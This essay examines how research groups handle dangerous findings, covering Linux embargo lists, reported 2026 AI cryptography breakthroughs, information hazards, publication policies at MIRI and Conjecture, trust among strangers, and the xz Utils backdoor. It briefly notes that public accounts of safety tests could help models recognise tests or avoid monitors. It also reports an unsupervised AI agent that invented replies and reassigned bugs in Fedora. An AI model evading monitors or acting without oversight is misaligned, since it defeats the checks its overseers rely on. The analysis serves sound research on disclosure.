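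Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days, with less than seven preferred, and tells people who report flaws not to ask for longer. The details must go to the public list as soon as the embargo ends. According to Openwall, anyone reporting a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, must first tell the kernel's own security team and wait for a fix before writing to linux-distros, the distributors' list. The order matters because the kernel team's embargo starts when a fix exists, while the distributors' embargo starts with the first message, whether or not anyone has a fix.

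The leak formula helps explain the limit if *p* is a daily risk. If 100 people read a list and each has a 0.01% chance per day of leaking a flaw, the chance of at least one leak is about 7% over seven days, 13% over 14 days and 59% over 90 days. The daily rate is invented, but with any constant rate, halving a short embargo roughly halves the risk.

The lists can't sue or dismiss a member who leaks. The main penalty is losing access, and a distribution that lost it would hear about new flaws at the same time as attackers. Each new flaw would then put the distribution at a serious disadvantage, because its users expect prompt fixes. An anonymous member of a Discord server has much less to lose. Under the policy, members who reveal too much should also tell the list promptly, which gives the others a chance to publish early.

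The lists are good evidence that people in different places can handle confidential work online. They are weaker evidence that open groups can do so, because the lists' members represent known organisations that all want the same fix, and the members seldom need to keep a secret for more than two weeks. Much AI safety work would need secrecy for longer, and its results might give members a reason to publish first.

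AI is now putting pressure on even these short embargoes. In November 2026 the Linux kernel project revised its guide to reporting security bugs, adding rules for bugs found using AI. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) links the change to version 7.4. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reports that such bugs now go through the public process with no embargo. The reasoning is that several people with similar tools tend to find the same bug around the same time, so secrecy mostly delays the fix. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, Red Hat's Fox (2026) argues that the speed of AI shouldn't override a process that depends on people and trust. Red Hat has an interest in keeping the existing system, which gives it early warnings, but it also has to deliver fixes to many customers.

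The kernel's approach makes sense when maintainers can write a fix in days, but it would be much riskier for a flaw that takes years to remove.

### The cryptography findings of autumn 2026

No single maintainer can fix the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December. By then the secret had lasted for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the AI companies began talking privately in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, though they hadn't done so.

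On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Its press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". A joint statement by US agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat, but neither document named the broken method.

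The same day, outsiders began to narrow down which methods had the flaw. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) compared the algorithms that the NSA told organisations to look for with those it still accepted. The advisory singled out all but two larger elliptic curves (a common basis for encryption and digital signatures), but not RSA, an older method. Valsorda inferred that the widely used 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. These readings may not conflict, since Prince could have been giving cautious advice, but the public statements don't settle which methods have the flaw.

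Some of this leakage was unavoidable, because a list that tells defenders what to replace also shows attackers where to look. The NSA could have hidden the target better by telling everyone to replace everything at once, but organisations would then have been less sure what to do first.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that secrecy also hurt defenders, because the lack of solid information caused panic and could lead to a rushed migration that takes important systems offline. NIST, the US standards institute, published a statement on 3 December that named no algorithms. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak out. The Linux lists have a similar penalty, but they guarantee that details will come out within two weeks, whereas nobody has announced when the details in this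 case will be released.

The NSA also asked the companies to pause their research, but accounts differ on whether they all did. In a Reuters story published by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, unnamed sources said that all three had paused. Anthropic's work had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them complied. Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention a pause in their statement. They defend testing models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act, and say they are adding safeguards to stop their models helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

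The same Reuters story reports that the NSA is also considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do with models in this area. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

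The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts secrecy about particular findings but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), which the companies' statement cites, supports closer coordination with security agencies and time to prepare defences before anyone publishes a dangerous result. But she argues that cryptography is strong largely because researchers have spent decades attacking it in the open. Mathematical discoveries won't stay within one country or a few companies, so a slowdown by legitimate researchers wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar ones. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

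Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, so a third probably can too, which supports her point about containment. The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and each new result gives a thief more to take while the old cryptography is still in use. A short pause with a published end date could reduce that risk with modest drawbacks. An open-ended pause would remove the deadline that pushes maintainers to act and leave defenders guessing about which attacks are possible.

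Who runs the process also matters, because the NSA both protects US communications and breaks other people's. Seeing every significant finding first would give it a chance to use a weakness before anyone fixed it. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government instead, and wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk. The NSA's proposals would make independent work harder. Cryptographers outside the companies might need a clearance to see the findings, and public models might refuse to help them look for more.

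## Hazardous knowledge and dangerous-capability results

The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 will stop mattering once everyone has moved to newer standards, but there may never be an equivalent fix for a method that makes a virus spread more easily. Whoever discovers such a method can't just delay publication until there is a fix, so they have to decide whether to publish at all. In an open group, any member who knows the method can make that decision alone.

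### What makes information hazardous

Bostrom (2011) sorts information hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads, and three of the types matter most for AI safety. A data hazard is specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person can develop without being given the details. Sometimes the idea is only that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing to a particularly potent option, even when all the facts are already public, because this saves someone who wants to cause harm a lot of time searching through the many options.

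Attention hazards are easy to miss because each fact, checked separately, is already in a textbook. A reader would learn what to try first from a report that ranked the laboratory tasks on which an AI model helped novices most, even if the report contained no instructions. Secrecy can also draw attention to hazardous information. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can lead an adversary to think it is valuable. Outsiders similarly learned roughly where the weakness was from the NSA's list of algorithms to replace.

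AI safety researchers use the term for several different worries. The most familiar is that a result could help someone build a weapon. A tester might get a model to produce working instructions for growing a pathogen, and the transcript would be as dangerous as any other copy of the instructions. The danger comes from the few people who would misuse the result, and they would usually need only a small part of the work, so researchers can often publish the rest.

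A safety insight might also make AI systems more capable. Companies could then adopt it and reach dangerous systems sooner, without anyone being malicious. People who don't think faster progress is dangerous won't count this as a harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that then worked mainly on the theory of alignment, explained the problem with two comparisons in its *2018 Update*. Interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed, makes results more reliable but doesn't speed them up. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own work would resemble, and concluded that it might need to delay publication for a very long time.

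MIRI also recognised that this argument is weaker if existing methods are already close to human-level AI, since a new theory would then have little time to influence anything. That probably makes the worry less serious for abstract work today than in 2018, but it doesn't reduce the worry about practical training tricks, which a company could adopt within days.

The last worry is that a detailed public account of a safety test or a monitoring system might help a later model recognise the test or avoid the monitor, because developers train models on large amounts of public text.

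### Weighing publication

A researcher who is deciding whether to publish needs to compare what would happen with and without the publication. Suppose that publishing a result would help defenders prevent *b* units of harm a month, until they would have found it themselves *D* months from now. It would also help attackers cause *h* extra units a month, until they would have found it themselves after *A* months. Leaving everything else aside, publication reduces harm if

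*b* × *D* > *h* × *A*.

If *b* is 2, *h* is 5 and defenders would need a year to find the result, publication prevents 24 units of harm. If attackers would need three months to find it, publication adds 15 units of harm, so the researcher should publish. If they would need two years, publication adds 120 units, so the researcher should withhold the result.

In this model, the case for publishing depends on which side would otherwise find the result first, so the common argument that others will find it soon anyway does not settle the question. If attackers and defenders would both find it in the same month, *D* equals *A* and the timing cancels out. The stakes are then lower, but the answer still depends on whether *b* or *h* is larger.

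The estimates are also very uncertain when the possible harm is a catastrophe. A 1 in 10,000 chance each month of an attack that kills a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths a month, and a 1 in 100,000 chance to ten. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, yet the difference could easily reverse the decision. When the case is close, the researcher has some reason to wait, because they can still publish later but can't withdraw the result once it's out. Waiting still does harm if defenders needed the result in the meantime.

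In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine what determines how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers benefit less if they could make the discovery themselves, if they wouldn't understand the publication, or if they would still need expensive equipment and skills to use it. Defenders benefit more if they didn't already know about the danger, if many people will work on a solution, and if there is a solution that is easy to spread.

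Software flaws do well on most of these points. Programmers can often write a fix in weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand worldwide. Publishing research on a virus may protect people even less, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.

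They argue that AI misuse often exploits weaknesses that, like those in locks, are harder to fix than software flaws. In one of their examples, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. That habit is useful and can't be patched. Automatic detection helps only to a degree. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news so that others could study it, found that articles that had slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them.

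Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. They offer a framework with examples but don't count actual harms or estimate the fraction. They also leave out the ordinary benefits of science, which could justify publishing some results that help attackers slightly more than defenders. They make a stronger case that AI researchers shouldn't adopt the practices of software security without checking that the same conditions hold.

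Their advice on rediscovery is more debatable. They say a researcher should ignore the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing, because if every group reasoned that way about the others, all of them would publish. The researcher should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible where researchers can coordinate. But a group whose rivals have already submitted the same result to a journal gains very little by staying silent, and would do better to contact the rivals.

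### The unilateralist's curse

Even when several well-meaning people weigh the risks of publishing carefully, if they do so separately, the most optimistic one can end up deciding for everybody. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think that publishing would be too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

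In their model, each person's estimate of a result's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, someone who overestimates it by enough will publish. Suppose ten people can each publish a dangerous result, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The arithmetic is the same as for leaks, except that *p* is now the probability of an honest misjudgement. Choosing trustworthy people won't solve the problem, because they also make mistakes.

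A shared veto, under which nobody publishes until everyone agrees, almost eliminates this kind of error, but it lets the most pessimistic person decide. The table assumes that each of the ten people misjudges 10% of dangerous results and 10% of safe results, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous result gets out | Chance that a safe result stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
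| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Everyone must agree | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

A majority vote does well on both counts because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Bostrom and colleagues also find that majority voting comes close to the best possible outcome in their simulations. Real groups will do worse than the table suggests, because people who trained in the same laboratory or read the same alarming report may well make the same mistake.

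Votes and vetoes also work only if everyone who could publish is identified and accepts the outcome. An open server has no complete list of these people, and someone who later makes the same discovery independently won't have agreed to accept the outcome. Voters need to know something about the result, so holding a vote spreads some of the information the group is trying to contain.

People can reduce the problem without discussing it. A person can assume that theirs is the most favourable estimate in the group and require a larger apparent benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated value should exceed 0.54 if two people could act and 1 if four could. Alternatively, the person can imagine how a majority of those who know would vote, and follow that. A member of an open group could do either, but would have to guess how many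 others have had the same idea.

The strongest evidence against such deference is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had clearance to read them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is not at all clear their principle would have done good on balance in the past, but suggest that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. Earlier scholars, they say, were perhaps so deferential that a bias towards acting alone did them good, whereas modern science rewards originality, so the same bias may now do more harm. They add that the imagined vote could include people outside the group, who might have supported Ellsberg.

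The objection is convincing for documents that expose official failure, because the insiders who would vote often have something to hide. It is much less convincing for a pathogen recipe, because a mistaken decision to publish could do far more harm than an unnecessary delay.

### Policies for handling hazards

MIRI adopted one of the strictest publication policies in November 2018. Most of its results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. Axios called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

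Fear of speeding up AI was only one of MIRI's reasons for the policy. Its staff also thought that their half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time away from research. They had also noticed that people held back ideas when they felt they had to work out the consequences first. Researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. The policy let them tell a colleague an idea immediately and consider its dangers later, before sharing it outside MIRI. MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems.

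In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that its main non-public research project, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still undisclosed by default then. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Bourgon (2024), wrote that MIRI had changed course in 2023 and expected to put policy and communications ahead of research. By December 2025, it had a communications team, a governance team and "a small amount" of in-house alignment research (MIRI, 2025). MIRI doesn't seem to have announced an end to its 2018 nondisclosure policy, but the policy now covers far less research, and the governance team publishes much of its work.

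Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, tried to be more selective about what it released. Several of its founders came from EleutherAI, where they had found hazardous information hard to handle. EleutherAI never required members to release everything. It held back some ideas and avoided some projects, such as training a model larger than any that existed. But its members did much of their thinking in public, as they still do, so ideas often got out before anyone had considered whether they should.

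Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) therefore requires a decision at the start. The project leader and an appointed coordinator, at that time the chief executive, Connor Leahy, assign each project to one of three levels:

- Secret: only people named on a written list may know about it.
- Private: members of specified groups may know, for example the staff of another alignment organisation.
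- Public: anyone may know. Messages in EleutherAI's public channels count as public.

At Conjecture, any new technical project that could conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret. To publish something private, every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must agree. Anyone who leaks deliberately loses their job, whatever their rank, but no one is fired for an honest mistake. Conjecture justifies the small groups with a version of the leak formula. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping the company's secrets, there is a 21% chance that all of them will.

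Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up AI development, not information about weapons. It is very strict about attention hazards. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses, or is even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, because competitors might then take the technique more seriously.

The drawback of requiring unanimity is that one cautious team member can block a decision, and the outside reviewers have no power to overrule them. Conjecture also describes the emotional strain of secrecy. Many of its staff were young immigrants who mostly socialised with colleagues, largely by talking about work. It expected stressed or isolated people to be more likely to break secrecy, and considered giving teams a trusted confidant who would know a project only in outline. The document was meant as a starting point, to be reviewed every quarter, so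 Conjecture's current rules may be quite different.

Anthropic decides case by case what to publish. It said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish work intended to make models more capable, although it publishes a lot of safety research. Its decisions can vary within a single subject. In its July 2026 cryptography announcement it published its attacks in detail, but in its December one it withheld methods that threatened systems in use. Both choices fit the comparison of benefit and harm above. Deciding case by case avoids withholding harmless work, but outsiders see only the results and can't tell how consistently Anthropic applies its criteria. The company also has commercial reasons to keep some of the same things secret.

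### Publishing dangerous-capability results in part

Shevlane and Dafoe list several things a researcher can release separately: the basic insight, detailed results, code, data, a trained model and easy-to-use tools. People gain most from a release when they have the skill to use it but not to produce it. A paper's central idea therefore mainly helps strong teams that hadn't thought of it, code helps people who couldn't write it from the paper, and a trained model helps those who can't afford the computing power to train one.

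OpenAI tried a gradual release in February 2019, when it announced its GPT-2 language model but withheld the larger versions. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own copy to show that withholding the model was futile. Their work showed that withholding a model delays others for only a limited time once they know what is possible, but not that everyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 could have built a copy. Publishing one saved those people the effort.

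The least revealing way to report a dangerous-capability evaluation is to publish only a summary. A useful summary includes the model version, the number of tasks, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how people performed without the model. It leaves out the tasks and the model's answers. Suppose evaluators report that a model raised novices' success rate at a laboratory task from 20% to 50%. With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 2 to 58 percentage points. With 200 in each group, it runs from about 21 to 39. Readers need the group sizes to judge how far to trust the result, and an attacker can't use them, so evaluators have little excuse for leaving them out.

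Evaluators can also publish scores and keep the questions private, as with the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025. Those scores gave the public a clear warning, but readers can't check whether the questions are fair or the marking is correct unless the evaluators let vetted outsiders see the questions.

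A public test can instead use safer questions as a proxy. The WMDP benchmark, released in 2024 with sensitive material removed, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Anyone can run and criticise it. But a model can do well on the proxy without being able to help with a real attack, and developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident.

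Hashed answers are a compromise between these two. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. The string is easy to compute, but the only known practical way to recover the text from it is by guessing. In hashmarking, a scheme Paul Bricman proposed in 2023, an evaluator publishes each question with the hash of its correct answer. Anyone can ask a model the question, hash its reply and check whether the two hashes match. The tester learns whether the model was right, but learns the answer only if the model gives it.

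Hashing works only for questions whose answers can be matched exactly and are hard to guess. An explanation of a laboratory procedure can't be matched exactly. If there are four options, an attacker can hash all four and learn the answer immediately. If the answer is one of 10,000 chemical names and each guess takes a second, the attacker needs less than three hours. With ten billion possible answers, the search would take about 317 years on one processor, or roughly four months on a thousand. The hash also confirms correct guesses, which could help someone who has narrowed a problem down to two possibilities. The questions stay visible, so hashing doesn't reduce attention hazards.

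### Objections to secrecy about hazards

Critics can fairly say that people assert hazards more often than they measure them. Bostrom explicitly leaves open how common and serious the hazards he describes are, and MIRI called its worry plausible but gave no example of a safety insight that had done damage. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of such evidence doesn't support the original alarm, though the delay may still have been useful.

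Researchers can measure the danger of publishing weapons information indirectly. They can't publish a recipe and wait for a catastrophe, which is the usual objection, but they can compare novices who have a model's help with novices who don't, using a harmless task that requires similar skills. Measuring whether an idea would speed up AI is harder. Whenever a group withholds such an idea, it could at least write down what harm it expects and how soon it thinks others will find the idea. Once someone else publishes it, the group can check those predictions. After a few years, it would know whether it tends to be too cautious.

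Secrecy also hides errors. The people in charge of MIRI's 2017 project took about three years to lose hope in it, and outsiders had little opportunity to tell them sooner or to learn afterwards what had gone wrong. The case proves little about whether secrecy caused the failure, since Soares didn't blame it and open alignment projects fail too. Publishing could still have helped MIRI find mistakes, even if, as MIRI had argued, outsiders got little out of its papers because they often misunderstood the reasons for the research. A critic who misreads several papers may still spot a real mistake in the next one. A better way to deal with hidden errors is to bring in a few outside reviewers under an agreement and ask them whether the work is correct as well as whether it is safe to release. Under its policy, Conjecture asks its outside advisers only about release.

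Newcomers learn what is acceptable mostly from examples, but nobody will show them the clearest examples of hazards. As a result, some will post things they shouldn't, and others will avoid harmless subjects. Conjecture's policy shows that an organisation can teach part of this in public, using scenarios that contain no secrets. In one, someone meets a researcher with an exciting idea related to a secret project and is afraid of missing the chance to discuss it. The advice is to listen, reveal nothing and go through the normal process later.

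A beginner who can't tell whether a particular experiment is dangerous needs someone to ask privately. Conjecture gave its staff a named coordinator. An open group could also name one or two experienced people and ask members to contact them before posting instructions for causing harm or methods that make training much faster. This would miss some hazards, and the people named would need the judgement to tell most members to go ahead and post.

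## How trust forms between people who have not met

A newcomer who privately asks an experienced member about a risky result is trusting someone they may know only as a username. The experienced member takes a similar chance on the newcomer. Each has to judge the other's competence, which is the ability to do the work well, and discretion, which is the ability and willingness to keep quiet about it. People easily confuse these two qualities.

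Public work is good evidence of a researcher's competence, because anyone can rerun their code, check their proofs or read how they answered criticism. It provides hardly any evidence of their discretion, because readers can't see what they have kept confidential.

Even people who have shared secrets with someone learn little from the absence of leaks. To be 95% confident that a person leaks fewer than 1% of the secrets they hear, you would have to tell them 299 and see none get out, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. That assumes you would notice every leak. If you noticed only one in ten, you would need about 3,000 secrets. Nobody has a record like that, so people rely on indirect signs, such as how someone behaves when they could profit by letting others down.

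### Experiments on trust at a distance

Researchers study trust with social dilemmas, games in which each player earns more by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Rocco (1996) reported one such experiment in *Cooperative Efforts in Electronic Contexts*, though it became better known through a 1998 paper. Twelve groups of six people, mostly strangers, played 28 rounds and stopped three times for discussion. Three groups talked in person, and six used only an email list. The other three used email after doing a team-building exercise together in person the day before.

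Cooperation collapsed in the email-only groups. Players reached agreements, but after each discussion one or two broke them and others followed. The groups that had met the day before cooperated almost as well as those that talked in person throughout. More people contributed ideas by email, though, and the groups using it found the best strategy sooner.

Only three groups met beforehand, and they also did an exercise, so either the meeting or the exercise could explain the result. The exercise may have mattered more. In a related experiment, strangers who got acquainted by text chat before playing trusted each other nearly as much as those who had met.

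*Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development* (Bos, Olson and colleagues, 2002) compared four ways of communicating. In groups of three, 198 strangers played a 30-round game. Each player had 30 tokens per round. Tokens a player kept doubled in value, while tokens put in a common pot tripled and were split equally among the three. If everyone contributed everything, each player got 90 tokens, compared with 60 if everyone kept everything. A player who kept everything while the other two contributed everything got 120, and the others got 60. A regular bonus for the highest earner made cheating more tempting.

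Every five rounds, each group talked in person, by video, by telephone or by text chat. The text groups earned significantly less than the others and broke more agreements. The video and telephone groups eventually cooperated about as much as those who met, but they took longer to do so, and their cooperation broke down more easily between discussions. Bos and colleagues call these effects delayed trust and fragile trust. Cheap conference telephones did about as well as an elaborate video system that allowed near eye contact, so seeing a face added little once players could hear each other.

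Text-only groups may just need more time to build trust. Wilson, Straus and McEvily (2006) followed 52 three-person teams over three weeks. Trust began lower in the teams that worked online, but rose to about the same level as in the teams that met in person. Bos and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Wilson in which the disadvantage of groups that used email also shrank over time.

In *Is Anybody Out There?* (1998), Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner studied 75 student teams working on real projects. Each team had four to six members, who lived in different countries and worked together online for eight weeks. Two weeks of trust-building exercises had a significant effect on how members saw each other. Jarvenpaa and Leidner's case studies in *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams* (1999) suggest that such teams can have "swift" trust, which means that members act as if they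 trust each other from the start because they have no time to find out whether they should. This trust seemed very fragile and temporary.

More recent experiments suggest that text has become less of a handicap. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2020), in *Communication, Expectations and Trust*, had 96 students play a game in which a sender gives some of $10 to a receiver. The experimenters triple the gift, and the receiver decides how much to return. The students played once, talked for ten minutes in groups of four, and played again with a different partner. A control group did not talk.

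| How they talked | Average sent before | Average sent after |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $5.83 | $9.17 |
| Facebook group | $4.17 | $8.42 |
| Anonymous text chat | $6.67 | $9.83 |
| Not at all | $6.58 | $6.17 |

With only 12 pairs in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences between the communication media. But talking at all had a large effect. After the anonymous chat, 11 of the 12 senders sent all their money. Ten expected the receiver to split the money equally, and nine receivers did.

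Distance may also matter independently of the medium. Bradner and Mark (2002), in *Why Distance Matters*, found that people using video or instant messaging were more likely to deceive a partner, and at first cooperated less, when they believed the partner was in a distant city rather than nearby.

All these experiments are better evidence about working together than about keeping secrets. Players could tell from their earnings that someone had cheated and could retaliate in the next round, whereas the victim of a leak may not find out for years, if ever. The stakes were small sums of money or a shared project, and no player had a secret to protect or had joined under a false identity to steal one.

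The experiments also show more about how readily people trust than about whether their trust is justified. Bos and colleagues acknowledge that their game measures only one kind of trust, that a partner won't exploit you. They think this is a good start towards trusting the partner in other ways, which seems reasonable among honest people. But if ten minutes of anonymous chat can persuade nearly everyone to hand over all their money, a group with a secret has a problem, because an impostor could win trust the same way.

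### The xz Utils backdoor

An impostor won this kind of trust in the project behind xz Utils, a free file-compression program that many Linux systems rely on. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Lasse Collin had maintained it for over a decade as an unpaid hobby.

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless patch to the project's mailing list. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code to reconstruct what followed. Jia Tan sent more patches, and Collin accepted the first in February 2022. In April someone called Jigar Kumar complained that the patches were taking too long, and in May another, called Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained part of the project. Collin explained in June that long-term mental health problems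 limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over some of the work.

Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities created to get Jia Tan more control, since many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else online, even in data breaches. If so, the pressure worked. On 29 June Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". By 30 December, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly. The following year Jia Tan published releases and arranged to receive the reports from Google's automated bug-testing service.

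Most of Jia Tan's work was legitimate. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches across several projects. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) found that the contributions to xz included more documentation and translations than program code. Only eight commits (recorded changes to the project) were malicious, all made in 2024.

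On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added files to the xz compression project that looked like test samples but contained hidden code. Compression projects normally include such files, and few people review them closely because they aren't readable text. The next day Jia Tan published a release with an altered build script that extracted the code and added it to the xz library. On Debian, Fedora and some other systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly. The hidden code could therefore interfere with the login check and let an attacker with the right key run any command on the machine without logging in.

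The backdoor soon caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. On 9 March, Jia Tan published a new version that stopped the errors, and gave a false explanation of what had changed. Accounts with no other trace online then urged Debian to adopt the new version.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident after noticing that remote logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processing power. Freund (2024) reports in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He traced the delay to the xz library, and then to the release files. On 28 March he privately warned Debian and Openwall's mailing list for Linux distributors. He did not warn the xz project because someone inside it appeared to be responsible. He published his findings the next day.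 The backdoored versions had mostly reached only test releases of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of the backdoor being used.

Many outsiders joined the investigation of the xz backdoor. Przymus and Durieux count 322 people who took part in the project after the disclosure, compared with 19 active developers in the last stage of the attack. GitHub disabled the project's public repository for several days, which made it harder for outsiders to research what had happened, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*.

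Collin had more than a year of accurate evidence that Jia Tan was competent. He mistakenly treated it as evidence of good intentions, but it is hard to say what he should have noticed. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, searched public data on xz and 19 similar projects for people who had started approving their own changes without review soon after joining. The search picked out Jia Tan and three others, who all appeared to be genuine, from 1,996 contributors. One of the three had started after two months, compared with Jia Tan's ten, and had approved nearly twice as many changes. That person had taken over the project after meeting the former maintainer in person. Nealon designed the search knowing what Jia Tan had done, so it might miss an attacker who behaved differently.

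The case is also good evidence for openness. Freund didn't consider himself a security researcher, and he didn't need permission to measure the program, read its code and publish what he found. But he was lucky, and reading the public code would not have been enough. Collin (Larhzu) notes in *xz backdoor* that the code needed to trigger the backdoor was only in the release files, never in the public repository.

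Openness protects code much better than it protects secrets. The backdoor had to run on other people's computers, where it slowed down logins, but someone who copies a confidential file leaves the public nothing to inspect. A project can also check a contribution before accepting it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that several participants at an industry meeting now assume any contribution could be malicious. A project can't check how someone will treat a secret in the same way, because it finds out only after they know the secret. Deciding whom to tell is closer to a concern raised at a government meeting a few months later, where participants stressed the importance of knowing who is behind a piece of software (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026).

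### What trust costs an impostor

Jia Tan took over two years and several hundred patches to build a long public record. That much work would put off a prankster, but it is little for a government or criminal group that wants to break into many servers. The work is also getting easier. Jia Tan seems to have used translation software and a grammar checker to find easy contributions, and Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make such campaigns easier still. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person. *Rogue AI Agent Wrecked Fedora's Installer* (Kunal, 2026) describes an unsupervised AI agent that spent weeks reassigning bug reports and inventing replies in the Fedora Linux project, and got one change accepted into the installer. A record that began before such agents existed now counts for more than a recent one of the same length, which puts newcomers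 at a disadvantage.

Vouching forces an impostor to win over someone the group already trusts. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) reports that some projects now accept work only by invitation. Others are experimenting with tools such as Mitchell Hashimoto's Vouch, which lets people contribute only after a trusted maintainer vouches for them. Members can also "denounce" someone to block them, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch*. GitHub warns that restrictions can hurt well-meaning first-time contributors the most.

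A rule like this would have kept Kumar and Ens from vouching for Jia Tan, since nobody trusted them either. But once Jia Tan was a maintainer, Jia Tan could have vouched for any number of accomplices. Asking for two vouchers helps only if the vouchers have different evidence. If each is independently wrong about 5% of impostors, both will be wrong about 1 in 400. If both have read only the same public record, the figure could stay close to 1 in 20. The most useful voucher is someone who has shared unpublished work with the candidate, because that person has at least had a chance to see a leak.

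Giving people small tasks before sensitive ones does little to stop a patient impostor. Someone who wants the most valuable secret has every reason to keep the lesser ones, so the early tasks screen out careless people more than dishonest ones. Staged access is still useful because it limits the damage. In the XZ Utils attack, Lasse Collin had never given Jia Tan access to the project's main website or original code server, and he moved the project back there afterward. A group can also test discretion by wording each person's draft slightly differently, so that a leaked passage identifies its source. An impostor can defeat this by paraphrasing the draft or waiting for something better to leak.

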